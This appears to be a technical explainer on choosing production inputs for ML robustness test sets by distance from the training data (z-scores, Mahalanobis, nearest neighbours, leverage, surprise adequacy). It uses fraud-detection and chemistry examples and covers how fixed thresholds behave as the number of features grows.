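# Selecting production inputs for robustness testing: distance from the training data and its alternatives

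## Choosing test inputs from production: background

Robustness testing checks how a machine-learning model behaves on inputs that are unusual or that have changed since training. It needs a robustness test set, a collection of such inputs labelled with the correct answers. Developers can find these inputs in production, where the deployed model receives inputs from real use. Production usually supplies far more inputs than developers can label, so they have to choose which ones to include. A common rule is to choose those far from the training data. Developers can instead estimate how probable each input is, pick inputs on which the model is unsure, test whole batches for change, or choose inputs at random.

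The usual alternative to production data is a held-out set, a part of the original data that developers keep back from training. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, pointed out that held-out data almost always come from the same pool of samples as the training data, whereas situations in real operation differ from both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls such differences the norm, with examples such as images from another hospital's machines and speech in another accent. In figures that Lohn collected, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 got about 5% of words wrong on clean recordings of read text and about 23% wrong on Indian-accented speech. Human transcribers went from about 6% to 22% on the same recordings, so most of that gap probably reflects harder audio rather than something peculiar to the model. Even so, results on the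 clean recordings alone would have been a poor guide to performance on the accented ones.

Developers can also create unusual inputs. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Dadkhah, 2023) describes testers as having to either generate inputs or search large unlabelled collections. Lohn generated inputs by applying ten kinds of damage, such as blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten strengths to a thousand photographs. He ran five image classifiers on the results and found that accuracy mostly fell gradually. The damage did not change what the photographs showed, so the original labels still applied. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how often a given amount of blur will occur in use. The approach is weaker still for payment records, because changing the merchant or the country can produce a payment that could never happen, or one with a different correct answer.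 Inputs taken from production are known to occur, but labelling them costs money.

*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020), a study with the carmaker Hyundai, estimates the cost of labelling driving video for segmentation, where a worker colours in every object in a frame. At public prices of about 0.87 dollars per object per worker, one second of video cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars, assuming five to ten objects per frame, three workers and 24 frames per second. In other fields, the people qualified to label are scarce. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects vulnerabilities in code, where a security analyst may have to check the answers.

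### A fraud classifier with 200 labels a week

Card fraud combines most of these difficulties. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, draws on the help of an industrial partner to describe how a real system works. Each payment arrives with a few fields, such as merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. The system adds computed fields, such as the customer's average spending and the location of the last purchases. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud from these fields. Investigators telephone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments, but can check only a few a day. The system records any other payment as genuine if no cardholder disputes it within a period such as a month.

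Suppose a bank with a classifier of this kind receives a million transactions a day. Each transaction has numeric fields (amount, hours since the last payment, number of payments that day) and categorical fields (merchant type, country, card type). The bank's testers can buy 200 labels a week, or one for every 35,000 transactions.

They could instead wait for free labels, but these arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a real system: only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for true labels. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an error rate computed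 from late labels only lags behind the true one, provided that neither the delay nor the choice of which cases get labels depends on the model or on the true label. If either does, the error rate is biased. This happens with investigators' checks, because the model chose those payments as suspicious.

Investigators who label other payments have less time for likely frauds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, accounts for this conflict by counting analysts' audits of random payments against the same capacity as ordinary reviews. Each payment has a known chance of being selected for audit.

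Fraud is also very rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud at 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number in each half-year from 2022 to 2024. At 0.015%, the bank receives about 150 frauds a day, and 200 payments drawn at random contain 0.03 frauds on average. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found a higher rate, about 0.2%, in data on online purchases only. Even at that rate, 200 random payments would contain 0.4 frauds on average and two random sets in three would contain none, which is why a rule that narrows the search is appealing.

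### The distance rule and the intuition behind it

The rule is to include inputs more than *k* standard deviations from the training data. It is easy to apply to one numeric field. If the training payments average €60 with a standard deviation of €40, and *k* is 3, the rule selects every payment above €180. With many fields, testers need a single number for distance. They often use the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the distance from the mean by the variances and correlations of the fields. They can compute it on the fields themselves or on an embedding, the vector of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input. Kim and colleagues obtain such a vector by running the network on the input and recording the values of its internal units.

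Their argument for testing distant inputs is that a network should do well on inputs like the ones it was trained on, so testing it there is unlikely to uncover errors, and labels are better used on inputs whose vectors are far from the training vectors. This is partly right, since training rewards correct answers on the training data and puts little direct constraint on what the model does far away from it. But the argument assumes that more distant inputs are more unfamiliar, and that the model makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a thief who buys €45 of groceries with a stolen card produces a payment in the middle of the training data, and the classifier may well miss it.

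The threshold also does not depend on the budget. If a single field followed a normal distribution and nothing had changed since training, 0.27% of payments, or 2,700 a day, would still lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The testers can label only 200 a week, so they must raise *k*, take only the farthest payments, or sample among those that qualify. These choices lead to quite different test sets.

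### Rare inputs, out-of-distribution inputs and shift

The training distribution is the probability distribution that developers suppose their training data came from. They can't observe it directly and have only the sample. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard definition as ambiguous, because researchers can make progress on one kind of OOD data and believe they have made progress on all kinds. The paper distinguishes four kinds.

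A rare input differs from an out-of-distribution input because it comes from the training distribution, which seldom produces it. Distance from the training data cannot by itself distinguish the two. Suppose one payment in 10,000 in the training distribution is between €4,000 and €5,000, so the bank expects 100 of them a day. Then a software update at a large merchant makes its terminals send amounts in cents, and 200 daily payments of €40 to €50 arrive as €4,000 to €5,000. Judging by the amount alone, the probability that a €4,500 payment comes from the fault is now two in three. Before the update it was zero, although the payment was the same distance from the training data. A 45-cent payment from the faulty terminals arrives as €45 and looks ordinary. For this reason, *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats the question as a choice between two candidate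 distributions rather than a property of the input alone.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give a similar pair of examples for a European car that reads traffic signs. A European sign that appears in only a few training images is rare, while a Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the car was designed for. (They use the term OOD more loosely, and count the rare sign as OOD with respect to the model.) Either sign may cause a failure, but the repair for the European sign is to add more pictures of it to the training data, while the Chinese sign requires a decision about whether the car should be in China at all.

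When the stream as a whole changes, it helps to specify which part changed. Here, *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in *p(x)*, the distribution of inputs, while *p(y|x)*, the chance of each label for a given input, stays the same. In December people spend more and shop elsewhere, but a given payment is as likely to be fraudulent as an identical one in June.
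- **Label shift** is a change in *p(y)*, the share of each label, while the inputs that go with each label look as before. A fraud wave that raises the rate from 0.015% to 0.05% without any new methods is an example.
- **Concept drift** is a change in *p(y|x)* itself. If thieves begin to test stolen cards with €1 donations to charity, a payment that was nearly always genuine becomes suspicious, although it looks the same as ever.

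These definitions follow Hodge and colleagues, who call the last one "concept shift" and require *p(x)* to stay fixed. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the stream over time, including changes due to holiday shopping.

Distance rules respond very unevenly to these changes. In the fraud wave, payments stay as close to the training data as before, but each one's odds of fraud rise by a factor of about 3.3, so a payment that the classifier correctly scored at 10% should now be scored at 27%. With the charity donations, a distance rule may have nothing to measure. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports the general limit that only changes in *p(x)* can be detected without labels.

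### Scoring a score: AUROC

Researchers usually judge a distance, or any other score, by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if the positives are payments that the classifier gets wrong, and two misclassified payments have distances 5 and 2 while three correctly classified ones have distances 4, 3 and 1, the misclassified payment has the larger distance in four of the six pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.67.

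AUROC depends on which inputs count as positive. A test set built to find failures needs a score that separates errors from correct answers, and a distance that separates OOD inputs from training-like ones with an AUROC of 0.95 may do no better than guessing at that. AUROC also ignores how rare the positives are. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object to it for a similar reason. Investigators can check only a few alerts, so what matters is how many of those are frauds. If a score flags half of the bank's 150 daily frauds and 1% of genuine payments, it flags 75 frauds among some 10,000 genuine payments. Labeling 200 of the flagged payments at random would turn up one or two frauds.

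### Three purposes for one set of labels

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three purposes for a selected set, each as an optimisation problem under a fixed labelling budget. For finding failures, the best set is the one on which the model's accuracy is lowest. For estimating the error rate in use, it is the one on which the model's accuracy is closest to its accuracy on all the inputs. For retraining, it is the one that most improves the retrained model's performance on the remaining inputs. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists nearly the same purposes. Nobody can solve these problems directly, because the definitions depend on labels that do not exist yet, so every selection rule is a guess at a solution.

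It is hard for one set to serve the first two purposes, finding failures and estimating accuracy. A perfect failure-finding set would contain only errors, so an estimate based on it would put the error rate at 100%. Asgari and colleagues call the two aims "complementary but often conflicting", and in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the rule that found the most misclassified inputs also gave the worst estimates of accuracy.

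This problem is hard to correct under the distance rule. Suppose 2% of the bank's payments lie beyond the threshold, and the classifier gets 5% of them wrong, against 0.1% of the rest. The true error rate is then about 0.2%, but a test set drawn from beyond the threshold would show an error rate of about 5%, 25 times higher. About half of all errors would be on payments within the threshold, which the rule never selects. Statisticians can correct for uneven selection if they know each input's inclusion probability, which is its chance of entering the test set. They weight an input with a 1 in 100 chance as if it were 100 inputs. But a hard threshold gives most payments an inclusion probability of zero, so weighting the selected payments cannot account for the rest.

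Once developers have retrained a model on a set of inputs, its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere, so Zhang and colleagues measured improvement only on inputs they had not selected. The inputs that reveal the most useful failures are also not always good training material. Payments with amounts in cents are very useful to a tester, but the sensible response is to repair the terminals, because a classifier trained on those payments would learn the fault. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn of a related effect with investigators' feedback: a classifier trained only on the riskiest payments may be imprecise on the genuine ones that make up nearly all the traffic.

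The bank could split its weekly budget into 100 labels for distant payments and 100 for random ones. The random half would give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the classifier's error rate. If the classifier got all 100 random payments right, the testers could say with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 3%, which is fifteen times the true rate in the example above.

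## Rules that select inputs by distance from the training data

A distance rule requires five choices. The testers first choose a representation, which is the list of numbers that stands for each input. They then choose a reference in the training data, such as the overall mean, the mean of each class or the individual training points. They also choose a formula for the distance between an input and that reference, and a cut-off beyond which an input counts as distant. Last, they choose which of the distant inputs to label. Two rules that both select inputs "far from the training data" can pick different inputs because they differ in one of these choices.

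### Distance from the mean

The simplest representation of a payment is its own numeric fields. The z-score of a field is its difference from the training mean, counted in standard deviations:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / sⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value of field *j* in the new payment, and μⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that field in the training data. With several fields, a simple rule selects a payment if any of its z-scores is above *k* or below −*k*.

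Suppose the bank uses two fields. The amount has a mean of €60 and a standard deviation of €40. The customer's average payment over the past month has a mean of €60 and a standard deviation of €30. Customers who usually spend more also tend to spend more this time, so the two fields have a correlation of 0.8. Two payments arrive:

- Payment A is for €200, from a customer whose average is €165. Both z-scores are 3.5.
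- Payment B is for €120, from a customer whose average is €15. The z-scores are 1.5 and −1.5.

With *k* = 3, the z-score rule selects A and ignores B. But A is a fairly normal purchase by a big spender, while B is eight times what the customer usually pays. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In this formula x is the vector of fields, μ is the vector of their means, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of the variances of the fields and the covariances between them. For two fields with correlation *r*, the formula reduces to

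D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

For A this gives 4.9 / 0.36 = 13.6, so D is 3.7. For B it gives 8.1 / 0.36 = 22.5, so D is 4.7. B is now the more distant payment.

An equivalent definition shows why. The Mahalanobis distance is the largest z-score that an input can get on any weighted sum of the fields. For B, that sum is the z-score of the amount minus the z-score of the customer's average, which equals 3. Since the two fields usually rise together, this difference has a standard deviation of only 0.63 in the training data, so B's z-score on it is 3 / 0.63, or 4.7. The definition also implies that D is never smaller than the largest z-score on a single field. At the same *k*, the Mahalanobis rule therefore selects everything that the z-score rule selects, plus unusual combinations of values. The z-score rule can select inputs that the Mahalanobis rule misses only when the budget limits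 each rule to its farthest inputs.

A few bad records can distort the estimates that both distances depend on. If the bank adds one payment of €10,000 to 1,000 training payments with the mean and standard deviation above, the standard deviation of the amount rises from €40 to about €317, and the three-standard-deviation threshold rises from €180 to about €1,020. The Mahalanobis distance is also unreliable when fields nearly duplicate each other. If the data hold the amount in both euros and dollars, the two columns differ only by exchange rates and rounding, and a tiny discrepancy between them can produce a very large distance. If one column is an exact multiple of the other, S has no inverse and the distance cannot be calculated.

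### Class means, nearest neighbours and cosine distance

A single mean is a poor reference when the training data form several groups. For example, if the six training payments are €4, €5, €6, €114, €115 and €116, their mean is €60, so a new payment of €60 has a z-score of zero, although no training payment is within €50 of it.

If the groups match the classes that the model predicts, testers can compute a mean for each class and measure an input's distance either to the nearest class mean or to the mean of its predicted class. The two distances can be very different. For example, a payment that looks just like the frauds in the training data is close to the nearest class mean, which is the mean for fraud, but if the classifier labels it genuine, it is far from the mean of its predicted class. A tester would probably want to see that payment.

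Class means still assume that each class forms one compact group. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) objects that a network's embeddings may not meet this assumption, and uses the training points themselves as the reference. The score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training point, where *k* now counts neighbours instead of standard deviations:

rₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

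With *k* = 2 and the six payments above, a new payment of €60 is €54 from its second-nearest neighbour. A new payment of €117 is only €2 from its second-nearest neighbour, although its z-score is higher, at about 1.0. If there is more than one field, the testers must first put the fields on a common scale, or the field with the largest numbers will determine the result.

A larger *k* protects against stray records. If the training data contain one mistyped payment of €60,000, a new payment of €60,010 looks familiar when *k* = 1 because its nearest neighbour is €10 away. Its second-nearest neighbour is almost €60,000 away, so a larger *k* gives it a much higher score. Papers use the name "kNN score" for two quantities. *Catalyst* (2026) uses the average distance to the *k* nearest points, while other papers use the distance to the *k*th nearest point. If the three nearest points are at distances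 1, 1 and 50, the score for *k* = 3 is about 17 under the first definition and 50 under the second, so a threshold from one paper may not work with another paper's code.

In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) measured Mahalanobis distance in two ways: from the mean of the training data, and as an average over the five nearest training chemicals. They tested two models that predict how strongly chemicals build up in living things, using 108 chemicals from a second source. For one model, distance from the mean put five chemicals outside the training region, and excluding them raised the share of variation the model explained from 0.616 to 0.624. Distance to the nearest chemicals put 11 outside, and excluding those raised the share to 0.735. For the other model, each method excluded six chemicals, and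 the share fell slightly both times. These results show that the choice of reference can matter a good deal, but too few chemicals were excluded to establish which reference is better.

Cosine distance compares directions and ignores lengths. Testers use it mainly on embeddings, often with the centroid, another name for the mean vector, as the reference:

cosine distance = 1 − (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

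Let the centroid c be (3, 4). The embedding (6, 8) points in the same direction, so its cosine distance from c is 0, although its straight-line distance is 5. The embedding (4, 3) has a straight-line distance of only 1.4, but its cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The two distances therefore rank the two inputs in opposite order. Whether the length of an embedding means anything depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* discards the length by scaling every embedding to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two scaled embeddings is twice their cosine distance, so both distances give the same nearest neighbours.

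### The cut-off and the final choice

The cut-off of three standard deviations is based on a single normally distributed field. It has no such basis for a nearest-neighbour distance, and for a Mahalanobis distance the share of inputs beyond it changes with the number of fields. A common alternative is a percentile. According to *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), researchers typically set the threshold so that a high share of training-like data, such as 95%, passes. Testers need held-out payments to find this percentile for nearest-neighbour distances, because every training payment is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero.

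A percentile cut-off makes the number of selected inputs predictable, but it doesn't show whether the model fails on them. Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules for cut-offs in the literature on chemical models, so they tried five on the same Mahalanobis distances. Of the 108 chemicals, none were excluded by cut-offs at the largest training distance or at three times the average training distance. Cut-offs at twice the average and at the 95th percentile each excluded five, and a cut-off half a standard deviation above the average excluded 27.

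Testers who already have some labels can use the model's errors to set the cut-off. *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization* (Elsayad and Elsayad, 2026) does this for models that predict how strongly a compound inhibits an enzyme. It sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of distance among held-out compounds with acceptable predictions, meaning those within a factor of ten of the true value. Such a cut-off has a clearer meaning than a percentile of all the data, although its reliability depends on the held-out sample.

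If traffic is unchanged, 350,000 payments a week fall beyond a 95% threshold, and the testers still have to choose 200 of them. The farthest 200 may be near-copies of one another, for instance if they all come from one faulty terminal. A random draw of 200 would give each payment beyond the threshold a 1 in 1,750 chance of being chosen, and the testers could use the labels to estimate the error rate among all 350,000.

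### The leverage rule in chemistry

Chemists have an established distance rule for quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models. These models predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from descriptors, which are numbers computed from its molecular structure. European law lets companies use such predictions when laboratory data are lacking, so regulators need to know for which chemicals a model's predictions are reliable.

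In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for models of this kind. The third, in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". The explanatory note gives the reason: each model can make reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds a principle for single predictions, that the substance should lie within the model's domain. It prescribes no particular way of drawing the boundary. Leverage is one widely used way:

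h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

Here *x* holds the descriptors of the new chemical, and *X* is a table with one row for each training chemical. The warning value is 3(*p* + 1)/*n*, for *p* descriptors and *n* training chemicals.

Both formulas come from linear regression, where the leverage of a training chemical is the weight of its own measured value in the model's prediction for it. These leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters, which is *p* + 1 with the intercept, so their average is (*p* + 1)/*n*. The warning value is three times that average.

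Sahigara and colleagues describe leverage as proportional to the Mahalanobis distance. More exactly, it rises with the square of that distance. If X includes a column of ones for the intercept, then

h = 1/n + D² / (n − 1)

The leverage rule is thus a Mahalanobis rule on a different scale. For a large training set, the warning value corresponds to a distance D of about √(3p + 2). With one field, this distance is 2.2 standard deviations, so the rule would select any of the bank's payments above roughly €150. With 25 fields, the distance is 8.8.

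Hou, Ji and colleagues (2026) applied the rule in *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* to models of how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. They started with 5,636 descriptors for each chemical, dropped any that had a correlation above 0.95 with another, and kept the 25 most informative of the rest. Dropping the correlated descriptors also avoids the problem of near-duplicate fields. With 1,001 training chemicals, the warning value is 3 × 26 / 1,001, or about 0.08. Two studies of whether chemicals pass from the blood into the brain, *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* and *Evaluating the Incremental Value of Three-Dimensional Conformer Descriptors*, use the same formula with more descriptors. The last column of the table converts each warning value into a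 Mahalanobis distance.

| Study | Descriptors | Training chemicals | Warning value | Equivalent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 25 | 1,001 | 0.08 | 8.8 |
| *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* | 40 | 740 | 0.166 | 11.0 |
| *Evaluating the Incremental Value of Three-Dimensional Conformer Descriptors* | 60 | 843 | 0.217 | 13.5 |

Hou and colleagues found 97.5% of their 199 test chemicals and 96.0% of their 299 validation chemicals inside the domain. They warn against reading much into this because all the chemicals came from the same inventory, so the high percentages mainly show that the subsets resemble one another. Their best single model was a large set of decision trees. For such a model, leverage is only a distance and doesn't measure how much a training chemical influences the prediction, as it does in linear regression.

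*Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* reports a typical error of 0.435 log units for the 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for the 13 outside. Nine of the 13 were outside because of their leverage. The other four had acceptable leverage, but the study placed them outside because the model's errors on them were unusually large. Including them raises the error outside the domain by definition, so the difference is weaker evidence for the boundary than it looks. The bank couldn't select inputs by the size of the model's error, because measuring it requires the correct answer.

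Chemists and testers also use the boundary for opposite purposes. Under the OECD framework, an assessor normally sets aside a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain, whereas a tester who follows the distance rule would label inputs that fall clearly outside it.

### Surprise adequacy

Software engineers developed a family of distance scores specifically for testing neural networks. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) compare the network's internal values for a new input, usually from one layer, with those for the training data. They call the vector of these values for an input x its activation trace, written α(x) here.

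**Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA)** starts from a kernel density estimate. This places a small bell-shaped bump K on each of the *n* training traces and averages their heights at the new input:

LSA(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) ]

Suppose the trace is a single number, the training traces are −1 and 1, and each bump is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new trace of 0 has a density of 0.24 and an LSA of 1.4, while a new trace of 4 has a density of 0.002 and an LSA of 6.1. For a classifier, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as the new input.

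**Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA)** is a ratio. Let *a* be the nearest training trace with the same predicted class as the new input, and let *b* be the training trace nearest to *a* with any other predicted class. Then

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − a‖ / ‖a − b‖

The numerator measures novelty, and the denominator depends on how near another class is. Suppose the traces are points in a plane. The training data contain genuine payments at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and a fraud at (10, 0), and the classifier calls every new payment genuine. A new payment at (−2, 0) is 2 units from the nearest genuine one, which is 10 units from the fraud, so its DSA is 2/10 = 0.2. Another at (7.5, 0) is 1.5 units from the nearest genuine payment, which is 4 units from the fraud, so its DSA is higher, at 1.5/4 = 0.375, even though it is closer to the training data. A payment far enough from the training data can still score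 higher than both, as one at (−20, 0) does with a DSA of 2.

The boundary part of the score is also rather rough. A payment at (6, 1.5) has the same DSA as the one at (7.5, 0), 0.375, although it lies off to the side and is much farther from the fraud. The denominator measures how close the neighbouring training data are to another class, regardless of the new input's direction from them.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo intended this mixture because they expected inputs near class boundaries to be more valuable for testing. However, a model's predictions are often uncertain near a boundary, so if DSA finds many errors, that does not necessarily show that models tend to fail on distant inputs. DSA also requires classes, so the 2018 study used only LSA for its driving models, which predict a steering angle rather than a class.

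**Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA)** is the Mahalanobis distance of the trace from the mean trace of its class, using that class's covariance matrix. Kim and colleagues introduced it in the Hyundai study because LSA was too slow. Their network labels every pixel of an image, so each pixel has its own trace. The first training set had 16,549 images of 172,032 pixels each, or about 2.8 billion traces, and LSA compares each new trace with every training trace of its class. MDSA needs only a mean and an inverse covariance matrix for each class, which can be computed once and stored.

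Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cut the running time by up to 97% by rewriting the original code. They then reduced it further by computing the scores against samples of the training data. One of their sampling methods keeps only the least surprising training inputs of each class, which is meant to help DSA in particular. DSA relies on single nearest points, so one noisy training input can give a strange new input near it a low surprise score.

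Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed choosing a test set that covers the whole range of surprise scores, rather than labelling only the most surprising inputs. To measure this surprise coverage, they divided the range from zero to an upper bound into equal intervals and calculated the share that contained at least one test input. The bound is necessary because extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. They set it by hand. For LSA it was 2,000 on one image classifier, 100 on another and 5 on a driving model, so a raw LSA value means little outside the network it came from.

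### Raw inputs, the model's own embedding or another model's

The formulas above work on any vector, and the choice of vector may matter more than the choice of formula. Elsayad and Elsayad represented each compound both as 100 numeric descriptors and as a 2,048-bit fingerprint that records which small fragments the molecule contains. Some compounds had acceptable leverage on the descriptors but fell outside the domain when the fingerprints were also considered. A few others had the same fingerprint as a training compound, which, they note, does not prove that the molecules were the same.

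For payments, measuring distance on the raw fields lets a tester see why a payment was distant, and the distance does not depend on the model. If a terminal sends cents instead of euros, for example, the error shows up directly in the amount. Distances between raw pixels are much less useful for images, because moving a photograph a few pixels to one side changes a large share of its pixel values but hardly changes what it shows.

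The tested model's own embedding avoids that problem, because training pushes the network to group inputs that need the same answer. It also reflects what the model responds to, but it leaves out differences the model ignores. If the fraud classifier has learned to ignore the country, a payment from a country that never appeared in the training data gets the same vector as an otherwise identical domestic one. Its distance from the training data is then no larger, even if the classifier makes an error because it ignores the country.

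The result also depends on the layer. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used LSA to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. On handwritten digits, LSA from an early layer detected one type of attack with an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC from the last hidden layer was 0.38, worse than guessing, because many of the altered images had lower surprise scores than the originals. On small colour photographs, a late layer reached 0.998 for one attack but only 0.63 for another, for which an early layer reached 0.93. Testers who don't know what kind of unusual input to expect cannot tell which layer to use. Weiss and colleagues also found that surprise scores can be highly sensitive to the random elements of training, so a bank would have to recompute the distances and set a new cut-off each time it retrained its classifier.

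An independent model, such as a general-purpose image network trained on other data, does not necessarily miss the same differences between inputs as the tested model, but it can miss others. A network trained to name objects may place a clear and a foggy photograph of the same street close together, even though the tested model fails in the fog. It may also separate photographs by a style that does not affect the tested model. The main practical advantage of an independent model is that it stays the same when the tested model changes, so two versions of a classifier can be compared on the same test set. If each version's own embedding were used to select its inputs, a difference in error rates could come from the test sets instead of the classifiers.

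## What mathematics shows about fixed thresholds in many dimensions

The share of ordinary inputs (those from the training distribution) that fall beyond a fixed cut-off changes with the number of features. A feature is one number in the representation, such as a payment amount or one entry of an embedding. For normally distributed features, simple formulas give that share exactly.

### How distance grows with the number of features

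Suppose that *d* features are independent and normal, and that the testers know their true means and standard deviations. The covariances are then zero, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared z-scores:

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

The sum of the squares of *d* independent standard normal values follows, by definition, the chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. The squared Mahalanobis distance D² has the same distribution when normal features are correlated, because the formula removes the correlations. Each z² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so D² has a mean of *d* and a variance of 2*d*. With 100 features, an ordinary input has a squared distance of about 100, which puts it about 10 from the mean, even if none of its features is unusual.

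For an even number of features, the share of ordinary inputs beyond a cut-off *c* is

P(D > c) = e^(−c²/2) × [1 + c²/2 + (c²/2)²/2! + (c²/2)³/3! + …]

with *d*/2 terms in the brackets. If *c* is 2, then c²/2 is also 2. Two features give one term, so the share is e⁻², or 13.5%. Ten features give five terms, which add up to 7, so the share is 7e⁻², or 94.7%. With a single feature it is the familiar 4.6%.

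Checking each feature separately leads to the same problem, but at a higher number of features. A normally distributed value has a 95.45% chance of lying within two standard deviations of its mean. The chance that ten independent values all do so is 0.9545¹⁰, or 63%, so a rule that selects any input with at least one feature outside that range will pick 37% of ordinary inputs. With 100 features, it will pick 99%.

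The table shows the share of ordinary inputs that each rule selects when the training set is large.

| Features | Distance above 2 | Distance above 3 | Any z-score beyond ±2 | Any z-score beyond ±3 | Leverage above the warning value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 0.27% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 1.1% | 8.9% | 0.54% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 53% | 37% | 2.7% | 0.04% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 24% | practically none |

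The leverage rule has the opposite problem. Its warning value corresponds to a squared distance D² of about 3*p* + 2 for *p* features. This value grows linearly with *p*, while the standard deviation of D² grows only with the square root of *p*. With one feature, the warning value is 2.8 standard deviations above the average D², and with ten it is 4.9.

In the study by Hou and colleagues, 2.5% to 4% of the chemicals outside the training set fell beyond a leverage boundary based on 25 descriptors. If the descriptors were normally distributed, fewer than one in 100,000 would. Their descriptors probably have much heavier tails, so the table is a poor guide to how many real inputs a rule will select. It does show that a cut-off borrowed from a problem with a different number of features may select a different share of inputs.

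In long embeddings, the choice of cut-off also becomes very delicate. With 768 features, a common length, the average squared distance is 768 and the typical distance is 27.7. A cut-off of 30 selects fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs, and a cut-off of 27 selects 84%. (An input exactly at the mean would be stranger than any of these, but its distance is zero, an oddity that matters again for density estimates.)

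### The effect of estimating the covariance

So far the testers have known the true means and covariances. In practice they estimate them from the training data, and the training points then look closer to the mean than fresh inputs do. If *n* training points provide the estimates, the average squared distance of those same points is exactly *d*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a fresh input from the same normal distribution, the expected value is

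d(n² − 1) / [n(n − d − 2)]

With 768 features and 1,000 training points, the first formula gives 767 and the second gives 3,339. The second is larger because, by chance, the 1,000 training points hardly vary in some directions of the 768-dimensional space. The Mahalanobis formula divides by the variance in each direction, so it greatly magnifies differences in those directions. These differences are small for the training points but usually larger for a fresh input.

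A training point's leverage cannot exceed 1, so its squared distance cannot exceed (*n* − 1)²/*n*, which is 998 in this example. Even if the testers set the cut-off at the largest training distance, practically every fresh input will lie beyond it.

More data reduce the gap, but slowly. With 10,000 training points, the average D² is 832 for fresh inputs and 768 for the training points. The standard deviation of D² is only about 40, so a cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training distances would select about half of all fresh inputs instead of 5%. With 100,000 points, it would select about 7%. Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class makes the problem worse. A bank with only a few hundred known frauds could not compute a Mahalanobis distance from the fraud class, because the matrix for 768 features has no inverse unless there are at least 769 cases.

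### Distance concentration

As the number of features grows, ordinary inputs' distances from the mean also vary less relative to their size. With one feature, an ordinary input may lie anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations away, while with 768 features, nearly all lie between 25.5 and 30 standard deviations away. Researchers call this distance concentration.

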